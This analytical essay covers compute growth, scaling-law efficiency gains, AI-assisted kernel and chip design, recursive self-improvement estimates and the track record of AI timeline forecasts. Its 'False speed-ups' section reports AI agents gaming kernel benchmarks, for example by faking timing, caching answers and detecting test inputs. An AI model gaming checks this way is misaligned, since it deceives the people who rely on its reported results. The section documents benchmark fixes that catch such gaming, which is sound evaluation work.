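> LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
>
> Early Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The Transformer has a larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. The table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match the Transformer, calculated from the two curves.

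| Transformer compute, FLOP | Loss above 1.9 | LSTM compute for the same loss, FLOP | Gain from the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280× |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300× |
| 10²⁴ | 0.55 | 5.8 × 10²⁷ | 5,800× |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5, although neither algorithm changes. The largest Transformers in the experiment used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so every row after the first is partly or wholly an extrapolation.

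A second improvement that depends on scale is a better balance between model size and training data. A 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues led developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Following the older rule wastes more compute as budgets rise. Ho and colleagues calculated that the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of 2024 frontier models.

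For a typical large budget in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

> 3,360 ≈ 352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else)

The first two factors make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain equals 2.1× a year over 11 years. It is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data, tokenizers or many small improvements might explain the gap.

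The extrapolation is sensitive to the difference between the exponents. If that difference were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would be 485 or 35,860. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might scale better.

### A one-time invention with a growing gain

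The gain in the table grows because training compute grows, even without new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1× a year in the training compute of notable models. At that rate, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 59% a year on the two curves. If compute grew by only 1.4× a year, the advantage would grow by 12% a year, and if compute stayed constant, the advantage would not grow.

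The Transformer is therefore a one-time invention whose benefit grows as long as budgets do. Researchers would need new inventions to sustain this growth after budgets level off. These may be hard to spot early, since a method that scales well can look unremarkable in a small experiment.

The growth rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A forecast based on progress since the LSTM can therefore predict steady gains for a developer who already uses all the methods behind that progress.

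Scale doesn't explain all recent progress, however. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely cause. Post-training may also have contributed, but developers publish too little about how much compute it uses for anyone to measure a trend.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She expects specialised chips to make unconventional ideas more expensive to pursue.

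The Transformer suits chips that multiply matrices because it can process every token of a training text at once, which lets the chip use each weight it fetches many times. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can fully process the next. When training on 128 texts of 2,048 tokens at a time, an LSTM can apply the weights that update its memory to only 128 tokens per step, while a Transformer can apply its weights to all 262,144. With 16-bit weights, 128 tokens allow about 128 operations per byte fetched, which limits an H100 to 43% of its peak speed unless the weights fit in on-chip memory. Gundlach and colleagues count operations rather than time, so their estimate of the Transformer's gain excludes this advantage.

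Because they count operations, their result also suggests that hardware was not the only reason the Transformer succeeded. Its loss would fall faster with compute even on a chip that ran both networks equally well. But hardware still had some influence on the comparison, since researchers had more reason to tune the network that ran well on their chips.

Specialisation can also mean that an algorithm that speeds up training on an old chip slows it down on a new one. Suppose a new training method needs a fifth as many operations as the old method but can't use tensor cores. On the V100, 16-bit arithmetic is four times as fast on tensor cores as on ordinary ones, so at equal utilisation the new method would train 1.25 times as fast as the old one. On the H100, it is more than seven times as fast on tensor cores, so the new method would take at least 1.4 times as long as the old one, despite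 still needing only a fifth as many operations.

Some researchers adapt their ideas to avoid this problem. GoogLeNet's designers took inspiration from sparse networks, in which most connections are missing, but used dense matrices because existing hardware could multiply them efficiently. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it token by token. The lost improvements would be hard to measure because researchers would never have developed them.

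### Whether hardware and algorithmic gains multiply

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the growth in compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is valid if the efficiency gain applies at the scale of the training run. According to the two curves, an analyst who measured the Transformer's gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP and applied it to a run of 10²² FLOP would underestimate the gain at the larger scale by a factor of about 90. Applying the large-scale figure to a small developer's run would overstate the gain by the same factor.

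The curves also mean that gains from hardware and algorithms are not independent. If a chip maker halves the price of computation and a developer buys twice as much, the equivalent LSTM compute rises 2.5-fold instead of twofold. The extra factor of 1.25 appears as algorithmic progress, although it came from buying more compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then have little effect until developers acquired more compute. The paper treats the evidence against a simple product as conclusive. That reads too much into Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation from small models, but their results do make full independence a poor default assumption.

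Software gains don't simply multiply with one another either. Multiplying the individual gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations predicted 21.7-fold progress, but the measured progress was 7.9-fold. Patel and Han's separate gains from data and recipes would multiply to 44-fold over six years, but the joint rate of 1.57× a year amounts to only 15-fold. Patel and Han still describe the two as mostly independent, because separate data and model effects explain 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. This shows that the effects on scores roughly add up, but the savings in compute may still not multiply.

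A method that saves operations may also lower utilisation, as mixture-of-experts models do, so an analyst has to measure utilisation for the new method rather than reuse the old figure.

Hardware can also affect how quickly researchers find better algorithms. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic innovations would not have happened without cheaper computation, because researchers find them by trial and error. This is hard to test because nobody can rerun the past decade with chips from 2012. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. If researchers need large experiments to tell which ideas work, slower growth in affordable compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

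## AI systems that write kernels and help design chips

Gains from chips and software would be self-reinforcing if better AI produced better kernels and chips, which were then used to train better AI. Google, Anthropic and others already use language models for parts of this work. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

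AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and selection. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
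2. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash or the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro) proposes edits to the parent.
3. The evaluation function runs the edited program on easy tests first and moves on to harder ones only if it does well.
4. The program and its scores go into the database, and an evolutionary algorithm picks the programs for later prompts.

The third step filters out edits that sound plausible but don't work. It also restricts AlphaEvolve to problems that a computer can score. Kernels suit AlphaEvolve well, because a computer can time a new kernel and compare its output with the old kernel's.

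Novikov and colleagues also tested which parts of the system matter in a search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Results were worse with only a small language model, and even worse when every prompt contained the same starting program. The effect of model size matters for the feedback loop because it means a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve. They did not repeat the test on kernels.

### A 1% saving in Gemini's training time

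When a kernel multiplies matrices in blocks, the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size in a kernel used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve changed only this rule, not the arithmetic, so a bad edit could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. It searched for a better rule using half of the matrix shapes collected from real use, and the engineers tested the result on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

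Amdahl's law gives the share of the run, f, that this kernel took:

> saving in total time = f × (1 − 1 ÷ kernel speed-up)
>
> 0.01 = f × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.23), so f ≈ 5.3%

If "23% faster" means that the kernel took 23% less time, its share of training time is 4.3%. Because the 1% is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Matrix multiplication took 61% of the running time in Ivanov and colleagues' BERT measurements. If Gemini is similar, most of its matrix multiplication ran in other kernels. Even cutting this kernel's running time to zero would have saved only about 5% of the training time.

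The saving counts as a 1% rise in utilisation in the identity for effective compute. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 3× a year, better algorithms raise effective compute by the same amount in about three days.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors still have room, or the reverse, and recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues don't break this figure down by type of chip, so the rule's effect on training is unknown. They also report a 32% speed-up of an attention kernel, but the kernel was for a model running inference on GPUs.

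The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). This is much larger than Gemini's 1% gain, probably mainly because Klarna's code was less tuned to begin with. Google has specialists who tune Gemini's kernels, which leaves less room for improvement.

### From 3 times to 52 times

Before releasing each new Claude model, Anthropic gives it the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and repeatedly rewrites and times it, aiming to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports an average speed-up of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach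 a 4-fold speed-up.

Anthropic warns that the 52-fold multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. If the whole gain came from better use of the chip, the starting code must have run at less than 2% of peak speed (1 ÷ 52). Large training runs already reach about 20 to 50% of peak, so better use of the chip can speed them up far less.

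The exercise is better evidence about the models' progress, because the code and the checks stayed the same while the speed-up the models achieved grew 17-fold in 11 months.

That skill may be more useful in research than in final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Researchers often write experimental code quickly and use it briefly, so nobody spends months tuning it. An AI system that tunes it cheaply would let them run more experiments on the same chips, though probably far fewer than 52 times as many.

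### False speed-ups

An AI system that searches for fast kernels can also find kernels that only appear fast because the tests are flawed. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said made common operations run 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks. Users who reran the kernels could not reproduce the results. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels pass the correctness check without performing the full computation.

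Better tests have since caught many such cases. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, 14.5% of all submissions. The most common trick was to calculate in a narrower number format than the task required and convert the answer back. Other kernels replaced the timing function, moved work to a part of the GPU that the timer didn't cover, or stored the correct answer during the check and returned it during the timing.

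*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a model has to write a kernel that beats PyTorch. The standard test fills its inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1. For the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test by the shape of its input and returned the input untouched. Because the input contained no negative numbers, this output was correct, and the kernel passed with a 374-fold speed-up.

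Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers. They also corrected KernelBench's standard baseline, which runs PyTorch in plain FP32. PyTorch has a setting that shortens the inputs to FP32 matrix multiplications to 19 bits so that they can run on tensor cores. A kernel that only turns on this setting looks much faster than the standard baseline.

The new baseline and hidden tests together lowered the average speed-up of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. Most of the drop came from the new baseline. On problems that chain several operations together, the new baseline alone cut the average speed-up from 1.67 times to 0.88 times, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85 times.

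The corrected average understates how useful the kernels are, because a developer can use only the ones that beat PyTorch and keep PyTorch for the rest. GPT-5.5's kernels were still faster on 52% of single operations and 65% of the chains. The models also wrote each kernel in a single attempt, without seeing how fast it ran.

Feedback makes a large difference. *JAXBench* (2026) compares AI-written TPU kernels with the output of XLA, Google's compiler. Gemini 3.1 Pro had up to 144 attempts at each of five kernels. When the attempts were independent, it produced a correct version of only one, and the average speed-up was 1.07 times, counting each failure as 1. When it could build on earlier attempts and had extra context, it solved all five, with an average speed-up of 3.8 times. The baseline also makes this result look better, because XLA generates code automatically, so a 4.5-fold gain on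 attention doesn't mean that the AI-written kernel beats one that experts have tuned by hand.

*AutoKernel* (2026) lists average speed-ups of 1.3 to 3.1 times reported for other AI systems. Given Zhang and colleagues' result, claims based on the standard KernelBench need rechecking.

Matching expert code is a harder goal. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent called KernelSeek wrote attention kernels for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, aiming to match or beat the expert-written FlashAttention kernels. The Blackwell version grew to 10,200 lines. Several of the decisive gains came from changes outside the kernel, such as removing a data copy that took 38 microseconds per call. KernelSeek's kernels compute only the forward pass, so they can be used for inference but not training. FlashAttention already reaches more than 70% of peak speed on both generations, which leaves little room for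 an agent that matches it to improve further.

### Circuits and chip layout

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. They gave it the circuit's description in the design language Verilog and asked it to reduce area and power use. It found bits that the circuit didn't need. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But the software that converts Verilog into logic gates independently found the same saving, so the finished chip probably gained little.

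By May 2026, Google DeepMind was describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, said the company had built one of AlphaEvolve's circuits, which he called counterintuitive but efficient, into the next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind gave no figures for area, power or speed, so outsiders can't judge how much the circuit improves the chip.

Google's use of AI for chip layout is older and more disputed. Layout includes deciding where to place large blocks, such as memories. Long wires between blocks slow the chip and use more power. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network could place these blocks in under six hours and match or beat human experts, who needed months. The network placed one block at a time and learned from a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. Google used the method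 for TPUs and later named it AlphaChip.

A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's layout method and published a comparison in 2023. A commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better than Google's method. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had used far less computation and had not first trained the network on other chips, which they consider essential. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand in 2024, with an addendum. Google's chip designs are confidential, so outsiders could not repeat the original experiment. The dispute concerns layout quality and design time, and neither side measured how much more training a dollar buys on the resulting chips.

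### Days for a kernel, years for a chip

Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the work on Gemini's kernel from several months to days. In its announcement of the same result, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind writes that the work previously took weeks. Google could use the resulting rule immediately on TPUs it already owned.

A better circuit takes much longer than a better kernel to reach a training run. Refining the circuit description alone takes skilled engineers months, and designing a whole chip often takes years. Google then has to manufacture the chips and install enough of them to matter. Even the first TPU, a simple chip, took 15 months to design, build and install.

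The complete loop also includes training a new model, and faster kernel work doesn't shorten that step. Suppose a laboratory spends 13 weeks on kernel work and then 26 weeks training and testing a model (both figures are invented). Cutting the kernel work to one week shortens the cycle from 39 weeks to 27, so the laboratory completes 1.4 times as many cycles a year. Eliminating the last week of kernel work would increase the number of cycles a year by only another 4%. For a chip with a three-year cycle, removing six months of circuit work would allow 1.2 times as many cycles in the same period. Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve's own feedback loop takes "on the order of months" and that the gains so far were moderate.

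### Whether the loop sustains itself

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.5% in the next development cycle, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total approaching 2%. If it is 1.1, each improvement leads to one 1.1 times as large, and the gains keep growing. Progress can still be fast when the number is below 1 if money and researchers keep arriving from outside. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

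Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR and his co-authors tried to estimate the strength of the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

> loop strength = return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of efficiency

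The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. They take both to be growing threefold a year, so the return is 1. Across existing models, a 1% increase in training compute raises the ECI by about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. For that gain to produce another 1% gain, each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15% (0.01 ÷ 0.065).

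The available evidence suggests a gain in output of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, because the sixteenth root of four is 1.09. The loop strength is then about 0.56. At that strength, a lasting 1% increase in research effort from outside the loop would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by 2.3% instead of 1%, but it would not set off endless growth.

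Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows well. The table repeats the calculation with two other estimates, keeping everything else the same.

| Source of the estimate | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Research effort needed per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 37% | No |
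| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 15% | No |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 7% | Yes |

The 9% estimate is no more certain. It comes from employees' guesses about a different model, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expects the true increase in output was somewhat lower. If output only doubled, the figure would be 4%. Research effort also includes computation for experiments, which rises less than engineers' output. But 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight ECI points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

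Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion, arguing that its data imply "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because each researcher can still direct far more work. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude is also getting better at research decisions. At 129 points where a researcher had chosen badly, a judging model rated Mythos Preview's next step better than the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

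OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds such work valuable, but the figure measures compute use rather than results.

These figures don't establish whether the gains are self-reinforcing. A laboratory whose researchers become four times as productive makes faster progress, but that progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips only if each new model raises their productivity enough. Anthropic doesn't calculate how much would be enough. It also reports that code review has become a bottleneck, because engineers struggle to review all the code that Claude writes.

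Kernel improvements are a weak basis for a lasting feedback loop because kernels cannot exceed the chip's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains with such a ceiling to produce "growth spurts" that fade unless AI also speeds up the parts of training that are harder to improve. Chip design has more room for improvement, but each round takes years, and Cunningham and colleagues still list hardware research as a future extension to their model.

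## How forecasters treated chips and software, and how their forecasts fared

Forecasters who extrapolate effective compute have to assume a growth rate for each of its factors. Several of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, and usually assumed 33% utilisation for GPUs. OpenAI could use both methods for AlexNet, and the results differed by 7%.

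OpenAI credited the 300,000-fold growth in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, partly to GPUs and TPUs but mainly to developers who used more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. AlexNet trained on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s each, while Nvidia's V100 of 2017 peaks at 125 trillion, 79 times as much. Even if AlphaGo Zero had run on chips that fast, more chips and longer runs would have had to supply the remaining factor of 3,800. Faster chips would then explain only about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Measured per dollar, their share is smaller, because newer chips cost more.

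In *On AI and Compute* (2019), Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that cost would end the trend. He found that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs. He expected the trend to last another 3.5 to 10 years at most, even if someone spent 1% of US economic output on a single project. *AI and Compute* (2022), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that costs would become unsustainable before the end of the decade even if compute per dollar doubled every two years.

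Better chips could not have postponed this limit for long. Suppose the largest run of 2018 used $5 million of hardware, in line with OpenAI's estimate of single-digit millions, and the limit was $200 billion, about 1% of US output. If compute prices halved every two years, spending would have to grow about eightfold a year and would reach the limit in five years. If prices halved every year, spending would reach the limit in six years.

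The trend slowed well before spending came near that limit. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017. GPT-3 used about twice as much two and a half years later, when a 3.4-month doubling time would have meant a more than 500-fold increase. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated from a larger set of models that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010.

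A commenter on *On AI and Compute* argued that companies develop specialised chips in response to demand for AI computation, and that the chips arrive late because they take time to design and test. This is consistent with Nvidia introducing tensor cores five years after AlexNet. If the commenter is right, a surge in spending leads to a burst of specialisation some years later, and a forecaster who measures chip progress during that burst will overestimate the long-term rate.

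### Cotra's inputs

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She mainly estimated how much computation this would take with 2020 methods, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs. The plausible amounts ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. She then multiplied spending, operations per dollar and the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020 to find when a developer could afford them. The median date was around 2050.

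Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and spending to double every two years after that until it approached 1% of the largest economy's output. She assumed that compute prices would halve every 2.5 years and that training would run at a third of the chips' peak speed.

The utilisation figure has held up, and her assumption that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025 was also close. At an illustrative rental price of 2 dollars an hour, an H100 running at a third of its peak does 5.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

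For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the number of operations needed halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she explains that many researchers could work directly on improving the score in such a narrow task, which was impossible for transformative AI because it didn't exist yet. Training transformative AI might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision and language. She added that she had done "very little research" on this input and that some readers would reasonably adjust it in the other direction.

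### How Cotra treated specialised chips

Cotra extended a trend in chip prices and also listed possible sources of a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years. Lennart Heim summarises these sources in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021).

| Source of the improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs for deep learning, such as shorter numbers and faster links between chips | 6 |
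| Chip makers spread research costs over more years as progress slows | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years | 2 |
| Economies of scale, greater specialisation and more intense optimisation | 2 |
| Product | 144 |

Specialised design accounts for the largest share of the gain, 36% on a logarithmic scale. Cotra fixed its size at sixfold, which makes it a one-time gain, equivalent to 9% a year if spread over 20 years.

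Cotra's price forecast is a smooth curve that doesn't show when any of these gains runs out. A 144-fold improvement in 20 years means prices halve every 2.8 years, slightly more slowly than she assumed. Her curve continues for about 50 years, until computation is a million times cheaper, so the remaining factor of about 7,000 has to come from sources outside the list. She considered her price forecast unreliable beyond 2040.

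Some of the design gains arrived early. Nvidia added FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024, and each doubled peak speed. If developers learn to use all of FP4's speed, number formats alone will have supplied a factor of four of the sixfold gain within about five years of the forecast. A smooth curve would then underestimate the gains in the first decade and overestimate those in the second.

Heim thought AI chips might improve by orders of magnitude if the field settled on one architecture. The field has largely settled on the Transformer, but Transformer-only chips are for inference, and training has not had a comparable gain.

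### Barnett's objection and the reply

In 2022, Matthew Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that compute prices would fall more slowly than Cotra expected. They had been halving every three to four years, and he expected that rate to hold or slow as chips approached physical limits. He gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

Cotra knew about the slower trend. She chose 2.5 years partly because the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through changes in the underlying technology, and partly because an adviser had told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a large improvement over the V100. Barnett considered the first argument weak and the second, which rests on a single new chip, even weaker.

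One commenter replied that his figures described computing in general, and that AI-specific chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic would probably cut the cost of computation for large training runs faster. The commenter thought specialisation might sustain this faster decline for ten years, but did not expect it to do so permanently.

Another participant, who works in the chip industry, gave a reason to doubt the long-run trend for any chip. The cost of a leading-edge factory doubles about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows. Someone replied that each factory also produces more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly stable. Even so, the trend can continue only while someone can pay for each new factory.

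Performance per dollar for AI chips has since grown faster than both Barnett and Cotra expected. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) found that it doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine learning research and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs of each period. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% a year corresponds to a doubling every two years, and Epoch AI's more recent 49% to one every 1.7 years. Over five years, performance per dollar would grow 2.4 to 3.2 times under Barnett's range, 4 times at Cotra's rate, and 5.6 to 7.3 times at 41% to 49% a year.

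Barnett's rate looks more accurate when the number format stays the same and the comparison starts after tensor cores arrived. From the V100 to the B300, 16-bit speed rose 44% a year. If prices rose 15% a year, as launch prices did over the longer period that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, speed per dollar rose about 25% a year and doubled every 3.1 years, which is within Barnett's range. Doubling the B300's speed to account for FP8 shortens the doubling time to 2.2 years, and using its full peak FP4 speed shortens it to 1.7.

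The commenter was therefore right about lower precision, and right about specialised chips if the tensor core counts as specialisation. The effect of networking is harder to see. Utilisation did not rise, but it did not collapse when clusters grew from a few thousand chips to 16,384, probably partly because links became faster. At Nvidia's pace so far, number formats would reach one bit around 2032, when the commenter's ten years would end.

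Forecasters with strong records in earlier contests did no better than Barnett. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with their predictions from a 2022 tournament. Their median predictions imply that compute prices halve every 4.1 years and that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost 35 million dollars. In 2024, 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s would already have cost 42 million dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour.

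### Which input was wrong

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which the foundation Open Philanthropy published, also treats effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute. Cotra set all the growth rates in advance, whereas Davidson's model derives some of them by simulating spending and research on software and chips. In the simulation, research speeds up as AI systems take over more of it. The model sets no separate limit for specialised circuits.

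John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data in 2025, and Alexander also applied most of the results to Cotra's forecast. According to Alexander, Davidson and Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold. The match between physical compute growth and the forecast for effective compute is a coincidence.

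Both forecasters had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, which leaves growth of about 2.8-fold a year for physical compute. The table shows the effect of correcting one input at a time.

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6× | 600× |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 2,200× |
| Algorithmic efficiency corrected | 8.3× | 40,000× |
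| Both corrected | 10.7× | 140,000× |

Algorithmic efficiency accounts for 77% of the error on a logarithmic scale. According to Alexander, the forecasts of spending and operations per dollar were both fairly accurate. Much of the error in physical compute came from the length of training runs, which both forecasters left out. Training runs grew longer each year, so developers got more operations from the same chips.

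Cotra's downward adjustment explains less than a third of the error in her forecast of algorithmic progress. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, she would have forecast algorithmic growth of 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3.0-fold. Alexander blames the choice of task, since AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019.

The exact share of the error due to algorithmic efficiency depends on how one summarises the forecasts. Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so no single yearly rate can represent that forecast. In Crox's own comparison, Davidson's model predicted 2.5-fold growth, and the observed growth was about 12-fold. By those figures, algorithmic efficiency accounts for slightly more than half of the error.

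A larger problem is that the 3.0-fold growth is also an estimate, with a reported range of 1.5- to 64-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports it with an estimate of about 3.5-fold a year from a different method, which compares how Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes perform on tasks of increasing length. But if the true rate were Patel and Han's 1.57-fold, effective compute would have grown only 5.7-fold a year. The error would then be much smaller, and its main cause would be physical compute, with algorithmic efficiency explaining 42%.

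Alexander writes that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's growth rates. In Crox's rerun, those rates alone moved the date at which AI could do almost every job only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a separate judgement that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. This judgement led Crox to lower the training compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

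Cotra's use of single values for price and algorithmic trends also made her forecast too confident. Barnett raised this in 2022, and according to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research did too. Barnett thought that allowing for the uncertainty would widen the forecast, and that this and slower chip progress together would make it later. The commenter who had defended specialised chips pointed out that a wider forecast also makes early dates more likely. Subsequent estimates of algorithmic progress moved the forecast towards earlier dates.

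### One projection with two assumptions

A forecaster who mistook a one-time gain from specialisation for a recurring one would overestimate future growth in speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of 41% a year includes the one-time gain from tensor cores, worth about 14% a year over the period of their data. Without it, speed per dollar grew about 24% a year, close to the 25% a year from the V100 to the B300.

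The projection below covers ten years. Spending doubles every two years, as Cotra assumed for the period after 2025. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and utilisation stays constant. In the one-time case, chips continue to improve at 24% a year. In the recurring case, designers keep finding gains as large as the one from the tensor core, and chips improve at 41% a year.

| Factor | One-time | Recurring |
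|---|---|---|
| Spending | 32× | 32× |
| Chips without further specialisation | 8.6× | 8.6× |
| Further specialisation | 1× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 59,000× | 59,000× |
| Effective compute | 16 million× | 59 million× |

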